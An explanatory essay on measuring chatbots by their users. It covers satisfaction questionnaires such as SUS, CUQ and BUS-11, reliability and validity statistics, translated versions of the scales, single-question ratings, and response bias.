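# Measuring chatbots by their users: satisfaction, motivation and task achievement

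## What user-centred evaluation measures

User-centred evaluation judges a chatbot, a program that people converse with in text or speech, by how it affects the people who use it. Most of these evaluations measure satisfaction (how far a user's experience of the chatbot meets their needs and expectations), motivation (what makes a person start and continue an activity) or task achievement (whether, and how fully, the user reached the goal of the conversation). Developers use the scores to decide which version of a chatbot to release, and researchers use them to compare designs.

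Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot to move a booking from Friday to Sunday. The chatbot immediately apologises for the trouble and confirms the change. The customer rates the conversation six out of seven and says they would use the chatbot again. But the booking in the airline's database is still for Friday, and the customer may not find out until they get to the airport. The conversation scored well on satisfaction and motivation but failed on task achievement.

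In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found that satisfaction ratings carried practically no information about whether a chatbot had done what the customer needed. Three people rated 150 conversations in which a language model played the customer of a shop or an airline, and a mostly automatic check of the database established whether the chatbot had succeeded. It had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying (at least five out of seven) and in 57.3% of the whole sample. Ratings of whether one would return were no more informative. Because the raters were outsiders reading transcripts and the customers were simulated, the figures cannot show how often real customers are satisfied when the chatbot has failed.

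The tick box in the airline example concerns motivation to use the chatbot again. A study of motivation has to say what users are motivated to do, because a pupil may be keen to keep chatting with a tutoring program but not at all keen to do the exercises.

### From an idea to a number

Nobody can observe satisfaction directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to chatbots. An instrument turns the construct into a number. It can be a questionnaire, a rating, or a measure taken from the conversation log. An item is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. A Likert item is a statement, such as "The chatbot understood what I wanted", with answers ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The airline customer's seven-point rating is an instrument with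 a single item.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) use a framework from the social sciences to describe how a concept becomes a measurement. Researchers start with everything people might mean by a word, narrow that to an explicit definition tied to something observable, and only then build an instrument and apply it. This order separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. Statistics cannot settle whether satisfaction with the airline's chatbot should include satisfaction with the fare, but data can help when researchers agree on the definition and doubt that the seven-point rating captures it. Published studies often blur the definition. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review, found work that treated even time and number of attempts as satisfaction.

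An instrument can measure too little of its construct, as when a satisfaction questionnaire covers only politeness. It can also measure something outside the construct, as when customers rate the chatbot highly because the new flight was cheap.

### Reliability, alpha and factor analysis

Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result, across its items or over time. The obvious check is to ask the same people twice, but this is awkward with chatbots because users may change their opinions for good reason in between. An airline customer, for example, may rate a chatbot differently after going to the airport. Cronbach's alpha, the most common index, requires only one round of answers. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and it rises when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others.

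*We Can Do Better*, a primer on attitude scales, gives a way to picture alpha. Split a six-item questionnaire into two halves of three items and see how well the half-scores agree. Do this for all ten possible splits and take the average. When the items vary equally, the calculation needs only the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r (0 when answers are unrelated, 1 when they move in perfect step):

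alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Adding items therefore raises alpha even when r is small. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, repeats an old illustration of the problem. In it, six items measure three unrelated things, two items for each, and items on the same thing have a correlation of 0.30. Only 3 of the 15 pairs are related, so r is 0.06 and alpha is 0.28. With eighteen such items, six for each thing, alpha rises to 0.64, even though the questionnaire still mixes three unrelated things.

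Researchers often accept a Cronbach's alpha of 0.70, though Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, report a preference for 0.80 to 0.95. But Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, warn that a value above 0.90 may mean that some items repeat the same question in different words. They also stress that alpha describes the answers of one sample, so researchers should recalculate it for each new sample.

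*Mind the Style* (2026), a chatbot experiment, adapted a 19-item questionnaire on satisfaction with interpersonal communication. The original questionnaire had reliability coefficients of roughly 0.90 to 0.97, while alpha in the chatbot sample was 0.71. The size of the drop is only approximate because the two figures come from different formulas. The study calls 0.71 high, but a questionnaire with many items can reach that alpha even when the items are only weakly related. With 19 items, an alpha of 0.71 implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.11. Boateng and colleagues regard items that correlate below 0.30 with the rest as candidates for removal.

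Researchers use factor analysis to check whether the items belong together. It looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together and attributes each group to an underlying factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor and, in the simple case, can be read as a correlation. On the airline's questionnaire, items about warmth and courtesy might load on one factor and items about speed and correct information on another. A single total would then combine two constructs. The usual advice is to keep items with loadings of 0.40 or more. A first analysis only proposes a structure, which researchers should then test on new respondents with confirmatory factor analysis.

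### Validity and comparability

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. A reliable score can still be invalid for a particular use. In the *GAUGE* experiment, the three readers agreed well with one another, but their ratings did not indicate whether the booking had changed.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that AI evaluation has neglected validity, and sets out the main kinds of evidence for it. Content validity concerns whether the items cover the whole construct. Criterion validity concerns whether the score agrees with an outside measure, for instance whether customers who say they would return do return. Convergent and discriminant evidence shows that the score correlates with measures of related constructs and not with measures of unrelated ones. If a satisfaction score followed how cheerful customers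 were before they opened the chat, that would be evidence against its validity.

None of this evidence validates an instrument permanently. Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Newton and Shaw, in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*, found no widespread professional consensus on what the word means, even though three American associations have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966.

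Comparability is whether scores mean the same thing across different studies, groups or systems. Using the same questionnaire does not guarantee it. If older customers think "the chatbot was easy to talk to" is about typing, and younger ones think it is about tone, equal scores do not mean equal satisfaction. Researchers can check for this problem with tests of measurement invariance, which show whether the factors, the loadings and other properties of the items are the same across groups.

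### The ISO definitions

The nearest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from ISO 9241-11 (2018), part of the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*. It defines usability as the extent to which a system, product or service lets "specified users" reach "specified goals" in a "specified context of use", and divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The British Standards Institution still listed this edition as current in 2026.

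Effectiveness, which is close to task achievement, is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources spent on them, such as time, effort and money. Satisfaction is the extent to which "the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses" to using the system meet the user's needs and expectations. Motivation is not one of these components.

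Because the definition of satisfaction includes users' expectations, two customers can have the same conversation with a chatbot and differ in how satisfied they are. Someone who expected a useless menu may be delighted by a chatbot that disappoints someone who expected a competent clerk. ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, so a usability score of 80 is incomplete without its context of use. That context includes the users, their goals and tasks, the resources available, and the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational environment.

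The standard doesn't describe a specific evaluation method or prescribe a questionnaire, though an annex gives examples of measures. So two teams can both follow it and produce numbers that aren't comparable.

### What counts as success

The "specified goals" vary a good deal between kinds of chatbot. They are simplest in customer service. According to Braggaar and colleagues, customer service users want a quick response, correct information and friendly treatment, and the conversation ends when the chatbot has dealt with the query. The company also has an interest in the result, because customers form an opinion of both the company and the chatbot.

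A tutoring chatbot that gives pupils the solution gets the homework done but may teach them nothing. The goal is to improve what pupils can later do without help. They have to keep working to get there, so motivation matters more for a tutoring chatbot than for an airline's. Tutoring can also be pleasant but incorrect. Bodhwani and colleagues examined a set of mathematics-tutoring conversations and found that, among those that people had rated at least eight out of ten, 38.7% failed a correctness check.

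Users of companionship chatbots may have no task to complete. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) develops a questionnaire for users of AI companions and compares its scores with measures of loneliness and of relatedness, the need to feel connected to others. A user could enjoy the chat without feeling less lonely. A long interaction can also mean different things. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) recounts that studies of social behaviour in chatbots have taken a longer interaction as a sign of engagement, whereas for the airline customer it is a drawback.

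General assistants are even harder to score, because the same program may be used for tasks as different as drafting a letter and explaining a tax form. The user sets the goal, may change it partway through, and may not state it. An evaluator has to ask the user what the goal was, guess it from the text, or assign an artificial task, and each choice changes what the score means.

In health, the goal is a sound decision about care, which users often cannot tell from a bad one. Health is therefore a good example of the difference between testing a chatbot's output and measuring its users.

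### Testing the output and measuring the users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues first gave ten medical scenarios directly to three language models. Doctors had written the scenarios, one of which described a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, in 56.3%.

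In the United Kingdom, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios as though they were the patient. Those who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. A control group, who could use whatever they would use at home, did as well at choosing the course of action and better at naming relevant conditions.

The transcripts show where the conversations failed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of them, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave incomplete information. Users also did not reliably include the models' correct suggestions in their answers. Neither medical exam questions nor simulations in which language models played the patients predicted these failures, and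 the simulated patients got better results than the real participants. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current chatbots, but the comparison still shows that testing only a model's output leaves out what users contribute and what they do with the answer.

Whether a measure describes the chatbot or what the customer got is easy to confuse with whether it is objective (from logs) or subjective (from users' answers). A log can provide both an error rate, which describes the chatbot, and a changed booking, which is what the customer got.

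### Two research traditions

Which measures a study uses depends heavily on the researchers' field. *Measure only what is measurable* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, GEM workshop, 2025) compares two fields that study customer-service chatbots. Language-technology researchers mostly measure intrinsic properties of the system and its replies, such as coherence, relevance and correctness. They prefer automatic scores, which are cheap and fast, and sometimes test the chatbot only with simulated users. Communication researchers mostly measure effects on users: satisfaction, attitude to the brand, and intention to buy or to use the chatbot again. They rely on interviews, or on experiments followed by questionnaires.

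When language-technology researchers do consult people, they often ask crowd workers to judge isolated replies, typically with one item per construct, so they cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha. Communication researchers use validated questionnaires but seldom analyse the complete chat logs, so they may learn that users were annoyed without learning which reply annoyed them.

Researchers could try to infer users' opinions from the conversation itself, but van Miltenburg and colleagues object that many conversations contain too little evidence for this, such as those in which the user only presses four buttons. They propose that researchers work out how rich a conversation must be for a given measure to make sense, and use questionnaires when it is not rich enough.

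Their paper counts task success among the things that a full conversation reveals. That is true when the answer is itself what the user came for, such as a shop's opening hours, but not for the airline customer, whose transcript contains a polite confirmation of a change that was never made. In the *GAUGE* experiment, a language model that was given only the conversation, and rated it as a customer would, did no better than chance at telling success from failure. Another did better when it was also given the customer's goal and the chatbot's actions in the company's systems, and rated how well the task had gone. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that larger set.

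## Satisfaction questionnaires

People usually fill in a satisfaction questionnaire just after using a chatbot, and the researcher combines their answers into one score. A single question takes less time to answer, but several can cover more aspects of satisfaction.

Four questionnaires come up often in chatbot research. The oldest is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996 for interactive systems of any kind. It has ten Likert items, each with five answer options. The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones unfavourable ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"). According to *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), a chatbot study that used SUS, the questionnaire is popular in industry because its scale is intuitive and it is reliable with small samples.

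UMUX-LITE is also meant for any system but has only two items. *UXBench* (2026) summarises them as whether the system meets the user's requirements and whether it is easy to use. Each item usually has seven possible answers.

The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) has sixteen items, arranged in pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable statement. For example, "The chatbot was welcoming during initial setup" is paired with "The chatbot seemed very unfriendly". *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) lists the questionnaire's topics, including the chatbot's personality, welcome, navigation, understanding and error handling. The Chatbot Usability Scale (BUS, from "Bot Usability Scale") has a 15-item version, BUS-15, and a shorter one, BUS-11. All the scale's items are favourable.

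### Scoring and agreement bias

Agreeing with an unfavourable statement counts against the chatbot, so SUS and CUQ reverse the answers to those items. A favourable item earns the answer minus 1, and an unfavourable item earns 5 minus the answer. Every item therefore contributes between 0 and 4 points. The ten SUS items can earn 40 points and the sixteen CUQ items 64, and the last step converts both totals to a scale of 0 to 100:

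SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (odd-numbered answers − 1) + sum of (5 − even-numbered answers)]

CUQ = (100 / 64) × [sum of (odd-numbered answers − 1) + sum of (5 − even-numbered answers)]

BUS-11 needs no reversal. A linear conversion to the same range is 25 × (average answer − 1).

Suppose a respondent answers 4 ("agree") to every item on all three questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Favourable items | Unfavourable items | Points | Score |
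|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUS | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| CUQ | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 32 of 64 | 50 |
| BUS-11 | 11 × 3 = 33 | none | 33 of 44 | 75 |

On CUQ, this respondent has agreed both that the chatbot was "very easy to use" and that it was "very complex". Contradictory answers like these cancel out to give the score of 50. On BUS-11, the same answers are consistent with each other. They could come from a fairly satisfied customer or from someone who tends to agree with whatever they read, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

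Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If it raises every answer by one point, SUS and CUQ scores stay the same, because the gain on the favourable items equals the loss on the unfavourable ones, but the BUS-11 score rises by 25. The gain and loss cancel exactly only when answers to both kinds of item can rise equally. If a user already gives 5 to every favourable statement, only their answers to the unfavourable ones can rise, which lowers the SUS or CUQ score.

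Agreement bias also affects reliability. It raises Cronbach's alpha when all the items are favourable, because it makes the answers more strongly correlated, and lowers alpha when some items are reversed, because it weakens their correlation with the rest. A higher alpha for BUS-11 than for a mixed questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that BUS-11 is the better instrument. With mixed wording, however, respondents can overlook a negative and researchers can make scoring mistakes.

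*A nurse versus a chatbot* (Tawfik, Ghallab and Moustafa, 2023) reports a trial in Egypt in which 50 women with breast cancer completed the CUQ after using a chatbot for advice on the side effects of chemotherapy. The average score was 78.03. None of the women agreed with any of the eight unfavourable statements, so agreement bias is unlikely to explain the high score.

The paper's account of the scoring is harder to follow, because it describes dividing a total out of 80 by 64 and multiplying by 100, which would give 125 to someone who answered 5 to every item. Applying the formula above to the published item averages does produce 78.03. The results table labels this number a "SUS score", although SUS has different items.

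Papers can also mix up benchmarks. Tawfik and colleagues give 68 out of 100 as the benchmark for SUS, while *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* gives 68 as the benchmark for CUQ. The average scores on the two questionnaires could be the same, but one questionnaire's benchmark shouldn't be used for the other, because people might score the same chatbot differently on each.

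### How researchers built the Chatbot Usability Scale

SUS and UMUX-LITE have no items on conversation, such as whether the chatbot kept track of what the user had told it. To fill this gap, *The Chatbot Usability Scale* (Borsci, Malizia and colleagues, 2021) started from 38 qualities that an earlier review had recommended to chatbot designers. It kept those a user could notice, added others from a literature search, and ended with 27.

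Eight designers or programmers, ten frequent users and eleven novices then rated how important each quality was, which left seventeen qualities. Focus groups helped turn these into statements, and a pilot study tested 42 candidate items. Exploratory factor analysis cut the 42 items to the 15 of BUS-15, in five groups: ease of finding the chatbot and its functions (two items), quality of the functions (seven), quality of the conversation and information (four), privacy (one) and waiting time (one).

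The 29 raters, 27 of them men, strongly influenced what the scale measures. Because of their ratings, it leaves out the chatbot's personality and the user's enjoyment, which earlier literature had treated as critical. That may be reasonable for customer service, where people mostly want an answer. But the ISO definition of satisfaction includes emotional responses, and no item in BUS-15 or BUS-11 concerns how the user felt. The scale mainly measures how good users thought the chatbot was. One item, on whether the chatbot understands what users want and helps them reach their goal, also covers the user's own view of task achievement.

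Borsci and colleagues also deliberately left out satisfaction with the company behind the chatbot, which marketing researchers often study. An airline's chatbot could therefore get a good BUS score from customers who don't intend to fly with the airline again.

### The validation of BUS-11

The team then tested the scale on new respondents in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale* (Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues, 2022). 209 participants provided usable data on 26 customer-service chatbots, including those of Amtrak, Lufthansa and HSBC. Each participant tried five to ten chatbots. A typical task was to ask Amtrak's chatbot the cost of storing luggage at a station during a stop in New York. After each conversation, the participant answered the 15 BUS items and the two UMUX-LITE items in random order. This produced 1,292 completed questionnaires: 426 in Dutch, 400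 in German, 356 in English and 110 in Spanish.

BUS-15 had an alpha of 0.90 and an acceptable fit to the five-factor model, but four of its items had loadings only just above the researchers' minimum of 0.6. Removing them produced BUS-11, with an alpha of 0.89. The comparative fit index improved from 0.924 to 0.945, where the researchers' minimum was 0.90. RMSEA, a measure of misfit, worsened slightly from 0.065 to 0.071, just above the researchers' limit of 0.07.

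A nine-item version without the privacy and waiting-time items did better on both measures, at 0.970 and 0.061, and also had an alpha of 0.89. The researchers still recommended BUS-11, because designers need to know what users think about privacy and speed. This was sensible for content, but it left two of the five factors with one item each, and neither alpha nor factor analysis can show how well a single item represents privacy or speed.

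BUS-11 scores agreed well with scores on the English and Spanish versions of UMUX-LITE, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68. Ignoring ties, this means that if one completed questionnaire ranked higher than another on BUS-11, it also ranked higher on UMUX-LITE about 84% of the time. This is convergent evidence of validity, but the method probably inflated the correlation. The same person answered both sets of items in the same sitting, and all the items were worded favourably, so mood and a tendency to agree could raise both scores together.

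Older participants gave slightly lower BUS-11 ratings. The effect was statistically significant, but age explained only 0.8% of the variation. On the paper's scale of 0 to 1, ratings fell by about 0.045 over a fifty-year age difference, while the chatbots' average ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.88. Age could still distort a comparison between two chatbots with similar scores if one had much older users.

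The translations of UMUX-LITE seem to have caused a larger shift. The researchers compared 503 questionnaires about five chatbots that people had rated in all four languages. UMUX-LITE scores were 0.13 lower in Dutch and 0.11 lower in German than in English, whereas BUS-15 scores did not differ significantly between languages. If Dutch and German speakers had liked the chatbots less, their BUS-15 scores should have been lower too. The wording of the two translated items is the likelier explanation, and the researchers excluded the Dutch and German versions from further analysis.

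The similar BUS-15 averages are encouraging, but showing that the items work the same way in every language would take a test of measurement invariance.

The paper prints the answer scales for BUS-15 and BUS-11 in opposite directions, with 5 meaning strong agreement in BUS-15 and strong disagreement in BUS-11. If two teams followed different tables and neither reversed the answers, a customer who agreed with every item would score 75 with one team and 25 with the other.

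### Measuring people and measuring designs

Developers use satisfaction scales to compare chatbots, but the usual statistics come from psychology, where the aim is to compare people. Martin Schmettow, one of the researchers who developed BUS, argues that these are different tasks and calls the comparison of designs "designometrics".

An airline might test an old and a new chatbot on two customers. Maya, who is easy to please, gives both chatbots 5 on every item, and Tom, who is hard to please, gives both 2. Cronbach's alpha is perfect, because a customer who gives a high answer to one item gives a high answer to all the others. The questionnaire has consistently measured how easily each customer is satisfied. But the two chatbots have identical averages, so the airline has learned nothing about which one to release.

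To find out how well a questionnaire measures chatbots, researchers have to average all the answers about each chatbot, so that each row of the table represents a chatbot instead of a person's answers. Factor analysis then shows whether chatbots that score high on one item also score high on related ones.

Borsci and colleagues did both analyses, and the model fit much worse when they arranged the BUS-11 data by chatbot. The comparative fit index fell to 0.86, below their target of 0.90, and RMSEA rose to 0.27, almost four times the limit. The estimated variance of the first item was also negative, which is impossible for a real variance.

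This does not prove that BUS-11 is bad at comparing chatbots, because the analysis had only 26 rows, one per chatbot. That is very few for a model with eleven items and five factors, and impossible variances are a known problem in small samples. The researchers proposed adding more chatbots. In their data, the total score can separate chatbots, since 22 of the other 25 had significantly higher averages than the lowest-rated one, which served as the baseline. But it has not been shown that chatbots differ along the scale's five dimensions, so a developer has better grounds for comparing total scores than for concluding that one chatbot has better functions and another better conversation.

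### The Chinese version

In *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) translated BUS-11 and tested it with 214 participants, who provided 438 evaluations of ten chatbots. The chatbots ranged from the customer-service bots of Taobao and the Bank of China to general assistants such as Doubao and Kimi. Of the participants, 67.3% were aged 18 to 24, and 93% had at least a bachelor's degree.

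The whole scale had an alpha of 0.92. Before the exploratory analysis, the researchers removed the privacy and waiting-time items because each was the only item in its factor. The other nine items fell into the same three groups as in the original scale, which the researchers named accessibility, interaction process quality and information quality. These three factors explained 56.1% of the variation in the answers. The researchers suggest that Chinese users may distinguish fewer aspects of usability than the original scale does. The result supports the original grouping of the nine items, but it cannot show whether Chinese users regard privacy or speed as separate matters, because the analysis left those items out.

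The reported statistics also conflict with one another. The alphas for the three groups were 0.79, 0.91 and 0.93, which imply average correlations of about 0.65, 0.77 and 0.77 between items in the same group. With correlations that high, three factors would have to explain at least 80% of the variation, but the reported figure is 56.1%. That figure and the alphas can hardly describe the same set of answers, and we can't tell which is wrong without the data.

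Some of the published wording is also wrong. The English column of the translation table gives the privacy statement twice, once in place of the item about the right amount of information, though the Chinese text beside it is correct. In the table of factor loadings, "The chatbot only gives me the information I need" has become "This chatbot does not provide information relevant to my needs". This second mistake is probably in the English table and not in the questionnaire, because the Chinese text in the translation table is favourable and the item had a strong positive correlation with the rest of the scale. A negative statement should have correlated negatively with the other items, unless the researchers reversed its scores.

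The first item was deliberately changed in the Chinese version. The original, "The chatbot function was easily detectable", could mean that the chatbot was easy to spot on a website. The Chinese item is about finding the functions inside the chatbot and adds examples such as changing the avatar. A chatbot can be easy to spot and still have settings that are hard to find.

Ma and colleagues also discarded online questionnaires that people finished in less than five minutes, to remove careless answers. But the average time in their pilot with 15 people was only 5 minutes 20 seconds, so the rule probably removed many careful respondents. Elsewhere the paper gives a typical completion time of three to four minutes, which is below the cutoff.

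The number of evaluations is also inconsistent. The paper states that each of the 214 participants contributed three, which would make 642 rather than the final total of 438. Exclusions may explain the difference, but then many participants contributed fewer than three. The number per participant matters because the analysis treated all the evaluations as separate observations, although several could come from the same person.

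### The Russian and Turkish versions

*Evaluating Chatbot usability* (Rafikova and Voronin, 2025) tested a Russian version on 207 people. The participants answered questions about generative chatbots they had already used, mostly ChatGPT, instead of doing a set task. Alpha was 0.81. Unlike the Chinese study, this one also tested stability over time. When 98 people answered again after one to two months, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.83. Scores correlated at 0.845 with UMUX-LITE but at only 0.12 with general satisfaction with life. The low correlation with life satisfaction is useful discriminant evidence, because it suggests that high scores do not simply reflect general contentment.

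The five-factor model fit the Russian data very poorly, and the researchers kept a three-factor model with nine items, the same nine that Borsci and colleagues had tested as a shorter alternative to BUS-11. Rafikova and Voronin attribute the difference partly to culture, suggesting that Russian users care more about the quality of the dialogue and less about privacy.

The simpler explanation seems to be an error in how the failed model was set up or reported. The paper reports 66 degrees of freedom for it, but eleven items have only 66 variances and covariances between them, which would mean the model had estimated no loadings. An exploratory analysis of the same answers, with five components, sorted the items into the original five groups.

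*Unleashing the potential of Turkish chatbots* (Aktaş, Şişman and Borsci, 2025) tested the Turkish version with 557 evaluations of seven chatbots by 199 people. Alpha was 0.92, and scores correlated with UMUX-LITE at 0.69 (Kendall's tau). The five-factor model fitted very well, which appeared to confirm the original structure, but the factor for quality of functions correlated at 0.94 with the factor for quality of conversation and information. Respondents barely distinguished between the two, so a developer who reports both is close to reporting the same result twice.

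| Version | People | Evaluations | Alpha | Factor structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Dutch and Spanish (2022) | 209 | 1,292 | 0.89 | Five factors |
| Turkish (2025) | 199 | 557 | 0.92 | Five factors, two of them almost identical |
| Russian (2025) | 207 | 207 | 0.81 | Three factors, without privacy and waiting time |
| Chinese (2026) | 214 | 438 | 0.92 | Three factors, without privacy and waiting time |

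Other studies have found different numbers of factors. *Chatbot Usability Scale*, a separate Turkish adaptation with 406 students, found two factors and an alpha of 0.935. Because two studies in the same language disagree, culture is a less convincing explanation for differences between countries. *Conversational agents* (Wermter, 2023) cites later work by Borsci and Schmettow that found four factors in BUS-11. The total score has been reliable in all these versions, but the evidence for scoring each dimension separately is much weaker.

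The Turkish study also checked whether people had really used the chatbots. Participants had to say "goodbye" at the end of the conversation and later report how the chatbot had replied. They answered correctly in only 242 of the 557 cases, or 43.4%. The researchers kept all the data because satisfaction did not differ significantly between cases with correct and incorrect answers, and the five-factor model fitted both groups.

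Aktaş and colleagues see this as a sign that the scale is robust, but it could also be a warning. People who paid little attention to the conversation may still give similar answers to statements with similar meanings, such as "easy to understand" and "clear". The wording of the items can therefore produce a good factor structure even when the answers contain little information about the chatbot. The data fit either interpretation, because someone who forgot how the chatbot said goodbye may still have paid attention to the rest of the conversation.

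In 55 cases, participants failed to achieve their goal but still felt able to rate the chatbot. Their average satisfaction was 68.6%, compared with 77.8% for the others. The paper reports that this difference was not significant, but by its own averages, spreads and group sizes, the difference is about four times its standard error. Failure probably did reduce satisfaction, though participants who failed still gave fairly high ratings.

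These percentages are higher than they would be on a scale from 0 to 100, because Aktaş and colleagues divide the average answer by the maximum of 5. The lowest possible score is therefore 20, and a customer who answers 4 to everything scores 80 instead of 75. The 68.6% would be about 61 on a 0–100 scale.

### Shortened and borrowed questionnaires

Researchers often find that some items do not suit their chatbot. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a study of a chatbot that recommends products, left out the BUS-11 items on accessibility and privacy and kept the other eight. *Talk2X* (2025), which compared a chatbot with an ordinary website, used five BUS items and gave UMUX-LITE to both groups to compare them directly.

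Leaving out an irrelevant question is reasonable, since people can only guess at the answer, but it changes the score. In the Chinese data, the privacy item had by far the lowest average, at 2.80 out of 5. On a linear 0–100 scale, the same answers average about 66 with all eleven items and about 68 with only the eight that *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* kept. The gap would be larger for a chatbot that users found especially bad at explaining privacy.

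Other researchers borrow a questionnaire about conversations between people. *Mind the Style* did this in an experiment where a chatbot called NAVI helped people find an embassy on a map. The researchers took the 19-item Interpersonal Communication Satisfaction Inventory and replaced references to the other person with "NAVI". Respondents rated statements such as "The conversation flowed smoothly" from 1 to 7. Unfavourable items were reverse-scored, and totals could range from 19 to 133.

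NAVI had a friendly version and a direct one. The 155 people who used the friendly version scored about 102 on average, compared with 96 for the 157 who used the direct one. The inventory could therefore detect a difference between two designs, even though it was much less reliable here than in human conversations.

The lower reliability matters more for individual scores than for group averages. With an alpha of 0.71 and the spread of scores in this experiment, the typical error in one person's total is about nine points, larger than the six-point difference between the two versions. The experiment could still detect that difference because individual errors largely cancel out when averaged over more than 150 people. A researcher who used the same scores to pick out dissatisfied users would make many mistakes.

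The change of setting may explain part of the drop. The item "NAVI let me know I was communicating effectively" describes what a good listener does, and in a human conversation it probably goes together with a smooth exchange. But the researchers had instructed the direct version of NAVI not to offer encouragement, so someone could find its directions smooth and clear and still disagree with that item. This would weaken the correlation between the two items and lower alpha. The reversed items could also lower alpha if some respondents overlooked the negatives or tended to agree with everything.

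## Star ratings, thumbs and side-by-side votes

Few customers will answer eleven questions every time they use an airline's chatbot, so companies tend to ask a single question at the end of the chat or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This is quick for users, but researchers have no other responses to check the rating against, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

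### Turning one answer into a score

The customer satisfaction score usually comes from a question such as "How satisfied were you with this chat?", asked at the end of the conversation. If there are five possible answers, companies commonly report the percentage of respondents who chose one of the top two. Star ratings use much the same question, but companies normally report the average. An improvement can show up in one figure and not the other. If half the customers who used to give four stars now give five, the average rises but the satisfaction score stays the same.

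Another common question is how likely the customer is, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company or service. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6, so it runs from −100 to 100. A company gets a score of 30 if half its respondents answer 9 or 10 and a fifth answer 6 or below, but also if three in ten answer 9 or 10 and the rest answer 7 or 8. The question may reach customers by email some days later. By then the airline customer may have found out that the booking is still for Friday, but the answer may also depend on the flight, the fare and the luggage.

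Thumbs are voluntary and apply to one reply at a time. A company can report the share of thumbs that point up, or the number of thumbs down per thousand replies. If a chatbot gets 40 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down on 1,000 replies, 80% of the thumbs are favourable and 1% of the replies drew a complaint. Both figures are correct, but nobody has judged the other 950 replies. (Developers also train models on thumbs, which causes problems of its own.)

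### Who answers

Published response rates are scarce, but Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, allows a rough estimate. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 90,000 voters by January 2024 and estimates that more than a million people had visited by March. These figures suggest that fewer than one visitor in ten voted, although the visitor count covers two more months and includes people who only wanted to chat with one model.

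A low response rate skews ratings only when pleased and displeased users respond at different rates. Suppose 1,000 customers use the airline's chatbot. Of these, 600 are pleased and would give it five stars, and 400 are displeased and would give it two.

| Who answers | Pleased | Displeased | Average stars | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | 3.8 | 60% |
| 10% of the pleased, 30% of the displeased | 60 | 120 | 3.0 | 33% |
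| 30% of the pleased, 10% of the displeased | 180 | 40 | 4.5 | 82% |

If p is the true share of pleased customers, and a and b are the response rates of the pleased and the displeased, then

published satisfaction score = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The error depends only on the ratio of a to b. If the airline doubled both response rates with a reminder, it would get twice as many answers but the same error.

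Selective response can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a new version of the chatbot pleases only 500 of the 1,000 customers, and most of the displeased close the window in frustration before the question appears. If 30% of the pleased and 5% of the displeased answer, the airline receives 150 favourable ratings and 25 unfavourable ones. The satisfaction score rises from 82% to 86%, although the chatbot has got worse. The airline can't correct the score from the ratings alone, because it doesn't know how many of the customers who didn't answer were displeased. It could follow up a random sample of them and try hard to get an answer from each.

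### Politeness to computers

Users may rate a chatbot more favorably when it asks "How did I do?" than when they fill in a neutral form. People tend to give more positive answers when the person they are evaluating asks the question than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether the same happens with computers. In the first of two experiments, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better evaluations than those who answered on a different but identical computer or on paper.

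With only 30 people in three groups, the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to make a good impression on an interviewer presented as human than on one presented as a computer. The two findings are compatible, because people may be less polite to a computer than to a person but still more polite than they are on paper.

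What happens with current chatbots is less clear. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas today's chatbots can adapt to their users and remember them. After months of conversation, a user might be especially reluctant to criticise a companion chatbot, or feel free to be blunt with it.

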